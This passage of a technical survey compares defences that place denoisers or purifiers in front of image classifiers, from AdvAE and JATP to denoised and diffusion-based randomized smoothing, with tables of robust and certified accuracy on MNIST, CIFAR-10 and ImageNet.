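because the attacker can move every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Gu and Rigazio's reconstruction loss left the autoencoder free to amplify small changes in directions that matter to the classifier. AdvAE penalises that amplification directly, through the second term.

The first term on the right is the ordinary classification loss on clean images, so the objective gives some weight to clean accuracy. But the two terms can conflict, because an autoencoder can reduce its sensitivity by making its output depend less on the input, which may remove detail that the classifier needs. In the extreme case, it would return the same picture for every image. No attack could then change the classifier's prediction, but accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set would be only about 10%. The reconstruction term discourages this because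 it penalizes differences between the autoencoder's output and each clean image.

### Two values of λ

On MNIST, clean accuracy was 99.1% without the reconstruction term, half a percentage point below the undefended classifier. Li and colleagues considered the term unnecessary there and set λ to 0. On CIFAR-10 they set it to 1.

The difference probably comes from the images. A perturbation of at most 0.3 leaves a black pixel at or below 0.3 and a white one at or above 0.7, so an autoencoder can undo most of the attack by pushing each pixel towards black or white, whichever is closer, without losing much detail. Photographs have no such gap between pixel values, and an autoencoder that smooths away changes of 8/255 also smooths away real texture.

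With λ = 0, the MNIST autoencoder is trained only on the prediction loss under attack, and no part of that loss requires its output to look like a digit. Li and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unknown how faithfully AdvAE recovers inputs on either dataset. They also give no CIFAR-10 results for other values of λ, so it is unclear how much clean accuracy the reconstruction term preserved, or whether it reduced robustness.

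### White-box results

Li and colleagues tested each attack on 1,000 random test images and compared AdvAE with the guided denoiser and with adversarial training of the classifier. For the two defences with a purifier, they computed the attacks through the purifier and classifier together.

| Data and attack | Classifier alone | Guided denoiser | AdvAE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
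| MNIST, clean | 99.6% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| MNIST, fast gradient sign method, ε = 0.3 | 41.1% | 57.1% | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| MNIST, projected gradient descent, ε = 0.3 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.7% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 89.2% | 83.3% | 63.5% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign method, ε = 8/255 | 22.6% | 18.1% | 50.8% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent, ε = 8/255 | 10.4% | 9.7% | 43.6% | 48.2% |
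| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Like AdvAE, the guided denoiser uses a frozen classifier and a prediction loss, so AdvAE's lead of more than 90 percentage points on MNIST most likely comes from the source of its training attacks. Training with a prediction loss on stored attacks added almost no white-box robustness in either test.

AdvAE also did better than Defense-GAN, a purifier that replaces each input with the closest image that a trained generator can produce. The search for that image keeps an attacker from getting a useful gradient, so Li and colleagues used the usual shortcut of treating the search as though it returned its input unchanged. Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST was 44.0% under projected gradient descent.

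On CIFAR-10, AdvAE was less accurate than adversarial training, both on clean images and under projected gradient descent. The reasons to use it there are that it leaves the classifier unchanged and that the autoencoder might be reusable. The 4.6-point gap under attack is not very precise, because each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points with 1,000 test images. Li and colleagues also report only one training run.

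AdvAE reduces clean accuracy so much that it improves overall accuracy only if attacks are common. Suppose an attacker uses projected gradient descent against whichever system is in use and perturbs a share p of all inputs. Overall accuracy, in percent, is then 89.2(1 − p) + 10.4p for the undefended classifier and 63.5(1 − p) + 43.6p with AdvAE. AdvAE therefore gives more correct answers only if over 44% of inputs are attacked. For adversarial training, the threshold is 32%. An operator may still prefer AdvAE at lower attack rates if an error caused by an attacker does much more harm than an ordinary one.

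AdvAE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 62.7% and 63.1% under oblivious attacks, almost the same as on clean images. Black-box attacks through a substitute model reduced it only slightly further, to between 60.7% and 61.3%. Most of the accuracy loss in these tests also occurred on clean images, so the autoencoder removed nearly all the effect of attacks that were not computed through it.

The Carlini–Wagner results need careful interpretation because this attack has no fixed size limit. It can in principle always succeed, if necessary by turning the image into one of another class, so the 0.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is unsurprising. The length of the perturbation would be more informative, but Li and colleagues do not report it. They conclude that training on ℓ∞ attacks gives no extra protection against this attack on harder data. However, a robust system could also score near zero if the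 attack needed longer perturbations to succeed. The 82.7% accuracy on MNIST is more surprising, because the search failed on most digits even though a successful perturbation exists for each of them. This suggests that the attack's settings were too weak.

Li and colleagues used the same settings for projected gradient descent in training and testing. An attack with more steps or random restarts could find perturbations that a ten-step search misses, so 43.6% may overestimate robustness at ε = 8/255.

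### Using the autoencoder with other classifiers

Adversarial training has to be repeated for each new classifier, whereas an autoencoder can in principle be trained once and placed in front of many. Li and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training AdvAE with one convolutional network, X, and then using it with four other networks, A to D, trained on clean digits. A, B and C are convolutional, while D has two fully connected layers of 200 units.

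They also trained an autoencoder with X, A and B at once. For k classifiers, the objective adds up their losses:

minimise over r: Σᵢ E[ max over allowed δ of Lᵢ(Fᵢ(r(x + δ)), y) + λ·D(r(x), x) ]

Each classifier is attacked separately, because a perturbation that fools classifier A through the autoencoder may not fool classifier B. The attacks in the table are again white-box, computed through the autoencoder and the classifier under test at ε = 0.3.

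| Classifier under test | Clean, trained with X | Attacked, trained with X | Clean, trained with X, A and B | Attacked, trained with X, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.1% | 90.7% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| B | 96.8% | 88.2% | 99.1% | 93.8% |
| C | 96.5% | 90.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| D | 79.7% | 71.8% | 95.0% | 85.4% |

With the autoencoder trained on X alone, white-box accuracy was 94.8% for X, 4 to 7 points lower for the three convolutional networks, and 23 points lower for network D. Training with three classifiers, which did not include C or D, raised accuracy under attack by 2.5 points on C and 13.6 points on D.

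D's accuracy on clean digits roughly indicates how the autoencoder changes them. Gu and Rigazio's network with the same layer sizes misclassified 1.65% of clean digits, and D probably does about as well without a purifier. Behind AdvAE, D misclassified 20.3%. The autoencoder's outputs must therefore differ from ordinary digits in ways that cause errors in D but not in X. The loss permits this because it has no reconstruction term. Adding more classifiers recovered much of the lost accuracy, since an output that three different networks classify correctly is more likely to be classified correctly by a fourth.

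Li and colleagues did not test transfer on CIFAR-10, where λ was 1, so their experiments do not show whether the reconstruction term would have helped transfer there. They describe transfer between the larger networks they used for that dataset as a challenging research problem.

### A purifier that weakens a robust classifier

AdvAE protects a classifier that has no robustness of its own. Zhou and colleagues studied adding a purifier in front of a classifier that is already robust, for example because of adversarial training. In a white-box setting, the combination can be less robust than the classifier alone. They call this the robustness degradation effect.

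The effect is hard to see with an ordinary classifier, whose white-box accuracy is already close to zero, but it can matter with an adversarially trained one. Suppose the correct class leads by a score of 1, and let g now be the gradient of that lead with respect to the classifier's input. Under a limit on each pixel, the smallest change that erases the lead is roughly 1/‖g‖₁. If adversarial training has reduced ‖g‖₁ to 25, the attacker needs a change of 0.04 per pixel, or about 10/255, so the image is safe at the usual limit of 8/255. If a purifier then raises this sensitivity by half, to 37.5, the attacker needs only 6.8/255, and the image is no longer safe.

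For an ordinary classifier with ‖g‖₁ = 500, the change needed is about 0.5/255 without the purifier and 0.3/255 with it. The attack at 8/255 succeeds in both cases, so the harm does not show up in robust accuracy. Gu and Rigazio could see it in 2014 because they measured the distortion the attacker needed instead of accuracy at a fixed limit.

Zhou and colleagues identify two causes of this effect. The first is that researchers usually train purifiers on a fixed set of attacked images made without the purifier. Zhou's team therefore trained on what they call full adversarial examples, which are computed against the purifier and classifier together. This improved robustness but did not remove the effect completely.

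The second cause is the loss. Even a purifier trained on full adversarial examples may be scored only by how closely its outputs match the clean images. This loss does not measure the adversarial risk of the whole system, which is the system's expected loss under the worst allowed perturbation. Training on stronger attacks does not fix this, because even a small remaining error can cause the classifier to mislabel the image, as happened with the pixel-trained guided denoiser.

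### JATP's hybrid loss

JATP addresses both causes. It computes attacks against the whole system during training, and its loss combines a pixel term with an adversarial term based on the similarity of features. In outline, with φ for the classifier's features, φₓ for the features of the clean image, S for a distance between features and α for a weight,

minimise over r: E[ D(r(x′), x) + α·S(φ(r(x′)), φₓ) ]

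where x′ is the allowed perturbation of x that makes the feature distance S as large as possible. The attacker in training thus searches for the image whose features end up furthest from where they should be, and the purifier learns to bring them back. As in AdvAE, only the purifier changes.

The three designs differ mainly in where the attacked images come from and in which losses they combine.

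| | Guided denoiser | AdvAE | JATP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training attacks target | classifiers alone | purifier and classifier | purifier and classifier |
| Attacked images | made once | made during training | made during training |
| Prediction target | features, logits or label | label | features |
| Pixel term in the same loss | none | on clean images, weight 0 or 1 | yes |

An attack on features needs no label, and it can move an image's features away from those of the clean image even when the predicted class stays the same. It therefore depends less on one classifier's decisions than AdvAE's attack on the label loss does. But the features still come from the classifier used in training, so a purifier that restores only those features may not work well with a different network.

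Zhou and colleagues added the pixel term to JATP to improve transfer between classifiers. Ordinary adversarial training changes the classifier itself, so nobody expects the result to fit another model, but JATP updates only the purifier, which is meant to be reusable. The pixel term trains the purifier to reproduce the clean image, which suits every classifier trained on clean images, whatever its features are. Network D had low clean accuracy behind AdvAE, which had no pixel term on MNIST. This fits the argument, although network D also had a different architecture from the training network.

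In AdvAE, Li and colleagues added the reconstruction loss to protect clean accuracy with the classifier used in training. In JATP, it also keeps the purifier from specialising in that classifier. In both methods, it limits how the prediction loss can change the image, which may reduce white-box robustness with the original classifier.

Zhou and colleagues found that the degradation effect was smaller with JATP than with earlier purifiers across several target classifiers. Reducing this effect is a more modest goal than AdvAE's. If a classifier is already robust, a purifier is worth using only if it raises the classifier's white-box accuracy.

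### Re-tests of defences that adapt to each input

The degradation effect also appeared when other researchers re-tested published defences. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that run an optimisation for each test input, either to purify it or to adjust the model. AdvAE and JATP are not among them, since both use a fixed network at test time. But several of the nine pair a classifier with an auxiliary network, and some of these train the two jointly.

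The table covers six of the nine on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, each named after its first author. The last column gives the time to classify an image, relative to the classifier alone.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, as first reported | Robust accuracy, re-tested | Classifier alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi (2020), trained jointly | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian (2021), trained jointly | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
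| Hwang (2021) | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao (2021) | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Wu (2021) | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Kang (2021) | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |

The two jointly trained purifiers lost almost all of their reported robustness. Shi's defence adjusts each input before classification using a self-supervised loss, which needs no labels. Qian's adjusts the input with a single gradient step. The classifiers alone had little or no robustness, and adding the purifier raised it by only 3.7 percentage points for Shi's defence and 4.9 for Qian's. Joint training alone evidently does not make a purifier and classifier robust.

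The last four defences were built on robust classifiers and weakened all of them, by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points. Three of the four purify the input, and Kang's adds a layer inside the model. The smaller differences could partly reflect the choice of test images, but a re-test gives only an upper bound on robustness, so the true harm may be larger.

Another jointly trained defence, by Chen, is closer to Fortified Networks. It adjusts the activations at each layer to reduce their reconstruction error under a small autoencoder or a linear compression. Its reported accuracy of 34.5% fell to 5.6% in the re-test, at the much smaller limit of 2/255.

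Kang's defence shows how an evaluation can hide the effect. Its original tests included adversarial examples generated against the undefended classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and then transferred to the defended system. When AutoAttack fails to fool a classifier, it returns the original image unchanged. The undefended classifier resisted the attack on 53.9% of test images, so over half of the transferred "attacked" images were clean. The defended system classified 60.9% of the whole set correctly, which looked like an improvement of seven points.

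Croce and colleagues instead kept the most damaging perturbation they could find for every image, whether or not it fooled the undefended classifier. With these perturbations, accuracy fell to 52.2%. They still computed the attack without the defence, so the extra layer gave no benefit even against an attacker who did not know about it.

Their results set a useful standard for testing purifiers such as JATP. A test should report the white-box accuracy of the classifier alone, measured with an attack at least as strong as the one used on the full system. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a robust accuracy of 60% comes entirely from the classifier, or whether the purifier lowered it.

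### Masked autoencoders and a classification loss

In *Eliminating Adversarial Noise via Information Discard and Robust Representation Restoration* (2023), Zhou, Chen and colleagues repeat the warning that denoising models can fail and do harm in fully white-box settings. Their new method hides parts of the image with complementary masks to break up the adversarial pattern, then uses guided denoisers to restore the features needed for classification. In their tests, it reversed the negative effect of denoising models and was competitive with other defences under white-box attack.

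The most recent follow-up measures separately what a classification loss adds. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, start with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. They observed that small adversarial perturbations greatly worsen its reconstructions, because the network then draws on the wrong visible patches. Their purifier makes use of this. It changes the attacked image in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the reconstruction loss:

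xˢ = Clip( xˢ⁻¹ − η · sign(∇ₓ L_rec(xˢ⁻¹)) )

where L_rec is the squared error on the hidden patches, η is the step size and Clip limits the total change. This is projected gradient descent run by the defender. The attacker uses it to raise a classification loss, and the purifier uses it to lower a reconstruction loss.

A second version fine-tunes the autoencoder with a classification loss on attacks against the whole system, as AdvAE does from the start. Dou and colleagues also applied both versions to MaskDiT, a masked diffusion model. The white-box attack took 200 steps of projected gradient descent and averaged 20 gradients at each step to cancel the purifier's randomness. The perturbation limit was 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet.

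| Data and purifier | Clean, before fine-tuning | Clean, after | Attacked, before fine-tuning | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, masked autoencoder | 88.6% | 90.1% | 40.5% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10, MaskDiT | 92.0% | 93.1% | 50.6% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100, masked autoencoder | 65.3% | 66.3% | 14.3% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-100, MaskDiT | 70.0% | 69.9% | 24.4% | 29.9% |
| SVHN, masked autoencoder | 94.5% | 94.5% | 27.6% | 39.2% |
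| SVHN, MaskDiT | 94.9% | 95.4% | 46.6% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet, masked autoencoder | 67.5% | 78.9% | 24.8% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet, MaskDiT | 75.5% | 79.5% | 32.3% | 36.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack by 4.6 to 11.6 points in every row, while clean accuracy either improved or fell by less than 0.2 points. Training a purifier on attacks against the whole system therefore need not reduce clean accuracy as much as it did for AdvAE. One likely reason for the difference is that Dou and colleagues began with a network that had already learned to reconstruct images. Even so, the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier gets 96.8% of clean images right, 6.7 points more than it does with the fine-tuned masked autoencoder.

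These figures depend heavily on the attack. When Dou and colleagues approximated the gradient through the purifier instead of computing it exactly, accuracy with the fine-tuned masked autoencoder on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.2% to 80.2%, making the defence look nearly twice as robust as it is.

The choice of attack also affects their comparison with adversarial training. They used AutoAttack, under which the fine-tuned MaskDiT purifier scored 75.8% on CIFAR-10 and the best adversarially trained network scored 63.4%. But they cite evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion models. Under the stronger attack, the purifier scored 62.1%, slightly below the adversarially trained network's AutoAttack score.

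Dou and colleagues also tested whether the gain from a classification loss carries over to other classifiers. They fine-tuned the purifiers with WideResNet-28-10, then used them on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, WideResNet-70-16.

| Purifier in front of WideResNet-70-16 | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with the smaller network | Fine-tuned, main test with the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 42.2% | 44.3% | 47.9% |
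| MaskDiT | 52.1% | 58.4% | 63.9% |

If the last column is for purifiers fine-tuned with the larger network itself, about a third of the gain carried over for the masked autoencoder and about half for MaskDiT. The rest of the gain would then depend on which classifier guided the training, even though the two networks belong to the same family. The masked autoencoder's fraction is uncertain because a gain of two points is about the size of the sampling error for 512 test images.

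## Denoising before a certified classifier: reconstruction and stability losses

Robust accuracy measured with one attack can fall under a stronger one. Certified accuracy counts an input only if the classifier's answer is right and no perturbation within a stated size can change it, so apart from a small chance of statistical error, no later attack can lower it. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) obtained this guarantee for existing classifiers by placing a denoiser in front of them. On CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained only on a prediction loss usually gave higher certified accuracy than one trained on squared error. Two years later, a much larger denoiser trained without a prediction loss did better than both. Adding a prediction loss to a denoiser of that kind still raised certified accuracy by a few percentage points.

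### Randomized smoothing and the certified radius

The guarantee comes from randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier f into a more stable one by majority vote. The system makes many copies of the input x, adds fresh Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ to each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common class:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P[f(x + δ) = c]

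Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the outcome of this vote cannot change near x. If the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, then g returns the same class for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the radius is at least σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), the simpler form that most later papers use.

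This is because an attacker who moves x by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the vote shares cannot change much. In the worst case, f has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. The winning share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r < σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

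Suppose σ = 0.25 and the system labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that label is at least 0.89. Since Φ⁻¹(0.89) = 1.23, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.23 = 0.31. If all 10,000 copies agreed, the lower bound would be 0.9993 and the radius 0.80, the largest possible with this noise level and number of copies. Doubling σ doubles the radius for a given vote share, but makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers the share. The system abstains if the vote is too close.

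A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.31, spread evenly, changes each value by about 1.4/255. The usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 or 0.5 is therefore not comparable with robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a method with exact guarantees, describes two drawbacks of randomized smoothing. Certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network. Smoothing also has a small chance, typically below 0.1%, of certifying an input that is not robust, which the paper describes as too high for security-critical uses.

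### Removing known noise

An ordinary classifier performs poorly on noisy copies of an image. When Salman and colleagues applied smoothing directly to a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 7%. The usual remedy is to train the classifier on noisy images, but they kept the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser r in front of it, so that each copy's vote is f(r(x + δ)).

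This denoiser has an easier task than a purifier that must undo an attack, because it only has to remove noise of known distribution and size that the defender added. The attacker's perturbation may remain in its output. When x is clean, the noise meets the assumptions of Tweedie's formula exactly. If the input is an attacked image, the noise is centred on that image, but the guarantee still holds.

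The guarantee holds however poor the denoiser is, because the theorem applies to any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. A poor denoiser only lowers the vote share and shrinks the radius. Even an attacker with full knowledge of both networks cannot change a certified answer with a perturbation inside the radius, a protection that Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser lacked.

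### Squared error, stability and the hybrid

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, using clean images and random noise but no adversarial examples. Their reconstruction loss is the squared error

E ‖r(x + δ) − x‖²

and their prediction loss, which they call the stability loss, is

E[ L(F(r(x + δ)), f(x)) ]

Here L is cross-entropy, F gives the frozen classifier's probabilities, and f(x) is the class it assigns to the clean image. These two losses are the attacked reconstruction and attacked prediction terms of the four-term loss, each used alone and with x + δ in place of x′.

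The hybrid version first trains the denoiser on squared error, then fine-tunes it on the stability loss, instead of adding the two losses. The second stage doesn't penalize pixel error, so only the starting point and the short fine-tuning keep the output near the clean image.

The hybrid also takes much less compute than training on stability from the start. With the smallest CIFAR-10 denoiser, training on squared error took 90 passes through the data and fine-tuning on stability took 20 more, for a total of about 1.1 hours on one GPU. Training on stability alone took 600 passes and 9.8 hours. On ImageNet, fine-tuning added 36 to 42 hours on four GPUs, and Salman and colleagues did not train on stability alone because of the compute it would take.

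### Which loss gave the best certificates

Salman and colleagues use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe the defender's access to the classifier, not the attacker's. A defender with white-box access can train the denoiser by passing gradients through the classifier, while one with black-box access can only query it and has to train through surrogates, which are other classifiers for the same task.

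| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, known classifier | stability alone beat the hybrid and squared error |
| CIFAR-10, unknown classifier, 14 surrogates | stability alone was best at σ = 0.25; at σ = 0.50, squared error beat it at small radii |
| ImageNet, known classifier | the hybrid beat squared error |
| ImageNet, unknown classifier, one surrogate | the hybrid generally beat squared error |
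| Four commercial image services | the hybrid matched or beat squared error |

The ranking was therefore the same for known and unknown CIFAR-10 classifiers at σ = 0.25. Training with the stability loss alone depended on having many surrogate classifiers, while the hybrid worked about as well with one as with 14. As with AdvAE on MNIST, a prediction loss alone probably lets the denoiser produce patterns that only its training classifier recognises. Training with many classifiers discourages such patterns, as does starting from a denoiser that already reproduces clean images.

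This may also explain the reversal at σ = 0.50. Heavier noise hides more of the image, so the denoiser has to fill in more, and what it adds may suit the surrogates better than the unknown classifier. Salman and colleagues found that the number of surrogates mattered most at high noise. They do not explain the reversal, but point out that a defender interested in small radii would choose a lower noise level anyway, such as σ = 0.12, where certified accuracy is higher.

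The next table gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in parentheses. The classifier is a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. The last column is for classifiers trained on noisy images with Cohen and colleagues' method.

| Data and radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, unknown classifier | Denoiser, known classifier | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 32% (49%) | 48% (69%) | 50% (67%) | 62% (70%) |
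| ImageNet, 0.5 | 4% (12%) | 31% (56%) | 33% (60%) | 52% (70%) |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0% (0%) | 12% (34%) | 14% (38%) | 39% (62%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 7% (10%) | 45% (81%) | 56% (72%) | 59% (77%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 3% (9%) | 20% (68%) | 41% (62%) | 45% (77%) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% (16%) | 13% (21%) | 19% (44%) | 21% (65%) |

With a known CIFAR-10 classifier, certified accuracy using the denoiser was 2 to 4 points lower than with a classifier trained on noise. On ImageNet, it was 12 to 25 points lower. Not knowing the classifier lowered accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 but by only 2 on ImageNet, perhaps because the ImageNet surrogates, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34, are smaller versions of the ResNet-50 under test.

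Each entry uses the noise level that gives the best result at that radius, so a row can combine results from quite different systems. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, warn that a curve built this way does not describe any single classifier, because a real system would have to know in advance which noise level suits each image.

In an appendix, Salman and colleagues replaced the classifier's own answer with the true label as the target. Certified accuracy was comparable, and sometimes slightly better with the stability loss. A defender can therefore use unlabelled images without losing much certified accuracy. The two targets probably differ little, because a classifier usually labels most of its training images correctly.

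The hybrid denoiser gave better certified accuracy than the squared-error denoiser but reconstructed images less faithfully. On a photograph of an elephant with noise of σ = 1.0, it left visible artefacts that the squared-error denoiser did not. Salman and colleagues judged this from example images, so the size of the loss in fidelity is unclear.

They also tested image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models are secret. Both kinds of denoiser improved the certificates, including those fine-tuned through public ResNets. The test used only 100 images, with 100 noisy copies of each. Even a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies a radius of only about 0.38 at σ = 0.25.

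### Diffusion denoisers without a prediction loss

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) kept the voting procedure but replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise in many small steps, and other researchers use them to clean attacked images without a robustness guarantee. Their training amounts to denoising with a squared-error loss at many noise levels and doesn't involve a classifier.

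The only adjustment is to the input's scale, because a diffusion model shrinks the image as it adds noise. Its noisy image at step t is √αₜ·x + √(1 − αₜ)·noise. Carlini and colleagues choose the step at which (1 − αₜ)/αₜ = σ², multiply x + δ by √αₜ, and run the model once to estimate the clean image.

That single estimate is usually blurry but faithful. *DiffSmooth* (2023) shows that it approximates the mean of the images that the full diffusion process could generate, much like the conditional average that minimises squared error. The full random process gives sharper images but can add details that belong to another class. But the average is not always the best input for a classifier. A more advanced sampler without random steps raised a Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5. The accuracy of a larger vision transformer, which seems to tolerate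 blur better, rose only from 71.6% to 73.1%.

With single-step denoising, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 71.1% at radius 0.5, compared with Salman and colleagues' 33%. On CIFAR-10, it was 76.7% at radius 0.25 and 63.0% at radius 0.5, compared with their 56% and 41%. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 classifier on denoised images raised accuracy to 79.3% and 65.5%.

The smoothed system kept most of the classifiers' clean accuracy at low noise but lost much more of it at high noise. The ImageNet classifier scored 88.6% on clean images by itself. In the smoothed system, it scored 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.0. The CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 97.9% to 88.1%, 77.0% and 49.5% at the same noise levels.

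These figures do not isolate the denoiser's effect, because Carlini and colleagues also used much stronger classifiers. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer comparison by testing the diffusion denoiser with a ResNet-110, the architecture Salman and colleagues used.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
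|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom denoiser, Salman and colleagues | 56.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier unchanged | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on worst-case noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

The diffusion denoiser's lead at radius 0.25 fell from 20.7 points to 5.4 when the classifier architecture was the same. About three quarters of the improvement on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the stronger classifier. Even so, a large denoiser without a prediction loss did at least as well as a small one trained for classification. The 5.4-point lead is only two to three times the sampling error, because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 500 images.

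Part of the diffusion model's advantage comes from being trained on a range of noise. Carlini and colleagues trained several versions on CIFAR-10 and measured a vision transformer's accuracy on the denoised images.

| Noise in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test level only | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| All three test levels | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
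| Any level from 0 to 1 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

At σ = 0.5, training on a wider range of noise levels raised accuracy by 12 points without changing the type of loss. Salman and colleagues had trained each denoiser at a single noise level, so their stability loss in 2020 may have partly corrected a weakness in how they trained with squared error.

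### Adding a prediction loss to a diffusion denoiser

Jeong and Shin tested directly whether a prediction loss still helps a diffusion denoiser. They fine-tuned one on its original reconstruction loss and two prediction terms at once:

Loss = L_denoiser + λ·(L_Brier + α·L_AC)

The Brier term is the squared distance between the classifier's probabilities for the denoised image and the correct answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest). It leaves out images the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, since the denoiser has probably turned these into convincing images of another class. The second term, L_AC, applies when two noisy copies of an image receive the same wrong label. It pushes one copy away from that label, so the system is more likely to abstain than to give a confident wrong answer.

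The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. For comparison, Jeong and Shin also tried fine-tuning only the classifier, and fine-tuning both the classifier and the denoiser.

| Fine-tuned part | Clean (radius 0) | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75.3% | 62.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |
| Denoiser | 75.1% | 64.1% | 53.3% | 32.5% |
| Classifier | 76.0% | 64.7% | 52.7% | 32.4% |
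| Both | 75.2% | 64.7% | 53.5% | 32.5% |

The prediction loss still helps when the denoiser is better, but the remaining gain is modest. Fine-tuning the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 2.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points. At σ = 1.0, where denoising is harder, it raised certified accuracy at the same radius from 32.5% to 36.7%, and clean accuracy from 48.6% to 52.6%. Fine-tuning the classifier instead helped about as much, and fine-tuning both added little more. The two methods apparently correct much the same mismatch between the denoiser's output and the images the classifier was trained on.

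The choice of prediction loss also affected accuracy. In a system that tries high noise first and falls back to lower noise when the vote is unclear, cross-entropy raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 37.4% to 39.6%, while the Brier loss raised it to 41.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 80.5% to 77.9% with cross-entropy and 77.6% with the Brier loss. Adding L_AC to the Brier loss brought clean accuracy back up to 79.6%, with certified accuracy at 40.5%. Jeong and Shin suggest that cross-entropy pushes the confidence in each denoised image too strongly towards 1, which is often unrealistic under heavy noise.

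### Moving the prediction loss into the classifier

Retraining a diffusion model takes a lot of compute, so the strongest recent methods leave it unchanged and adapt the classifier. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the classifier mainly on denoised images that it still labels correctly. The other images may no longer show the original object, and training on them would then teach the classifier to give the original label to a picture of something else. On ImageNet, the method updates only 0.9 million parameters, about 1% of the classifier.

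Hedayatnia and colleagues instead search for the noise that most increases the classification loss after denoising. They draw random noise, adjust it to raise this loss, usually in a single step, and train the classifier on the result. They argue that a stability loss would suit the denoiser better than squared error, but that retraining a diffusion model with it is often impractical.

| ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
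|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues (2020), known classifier | 33% | 14% | 6% | not reported |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Jang and colleagues (2024) | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

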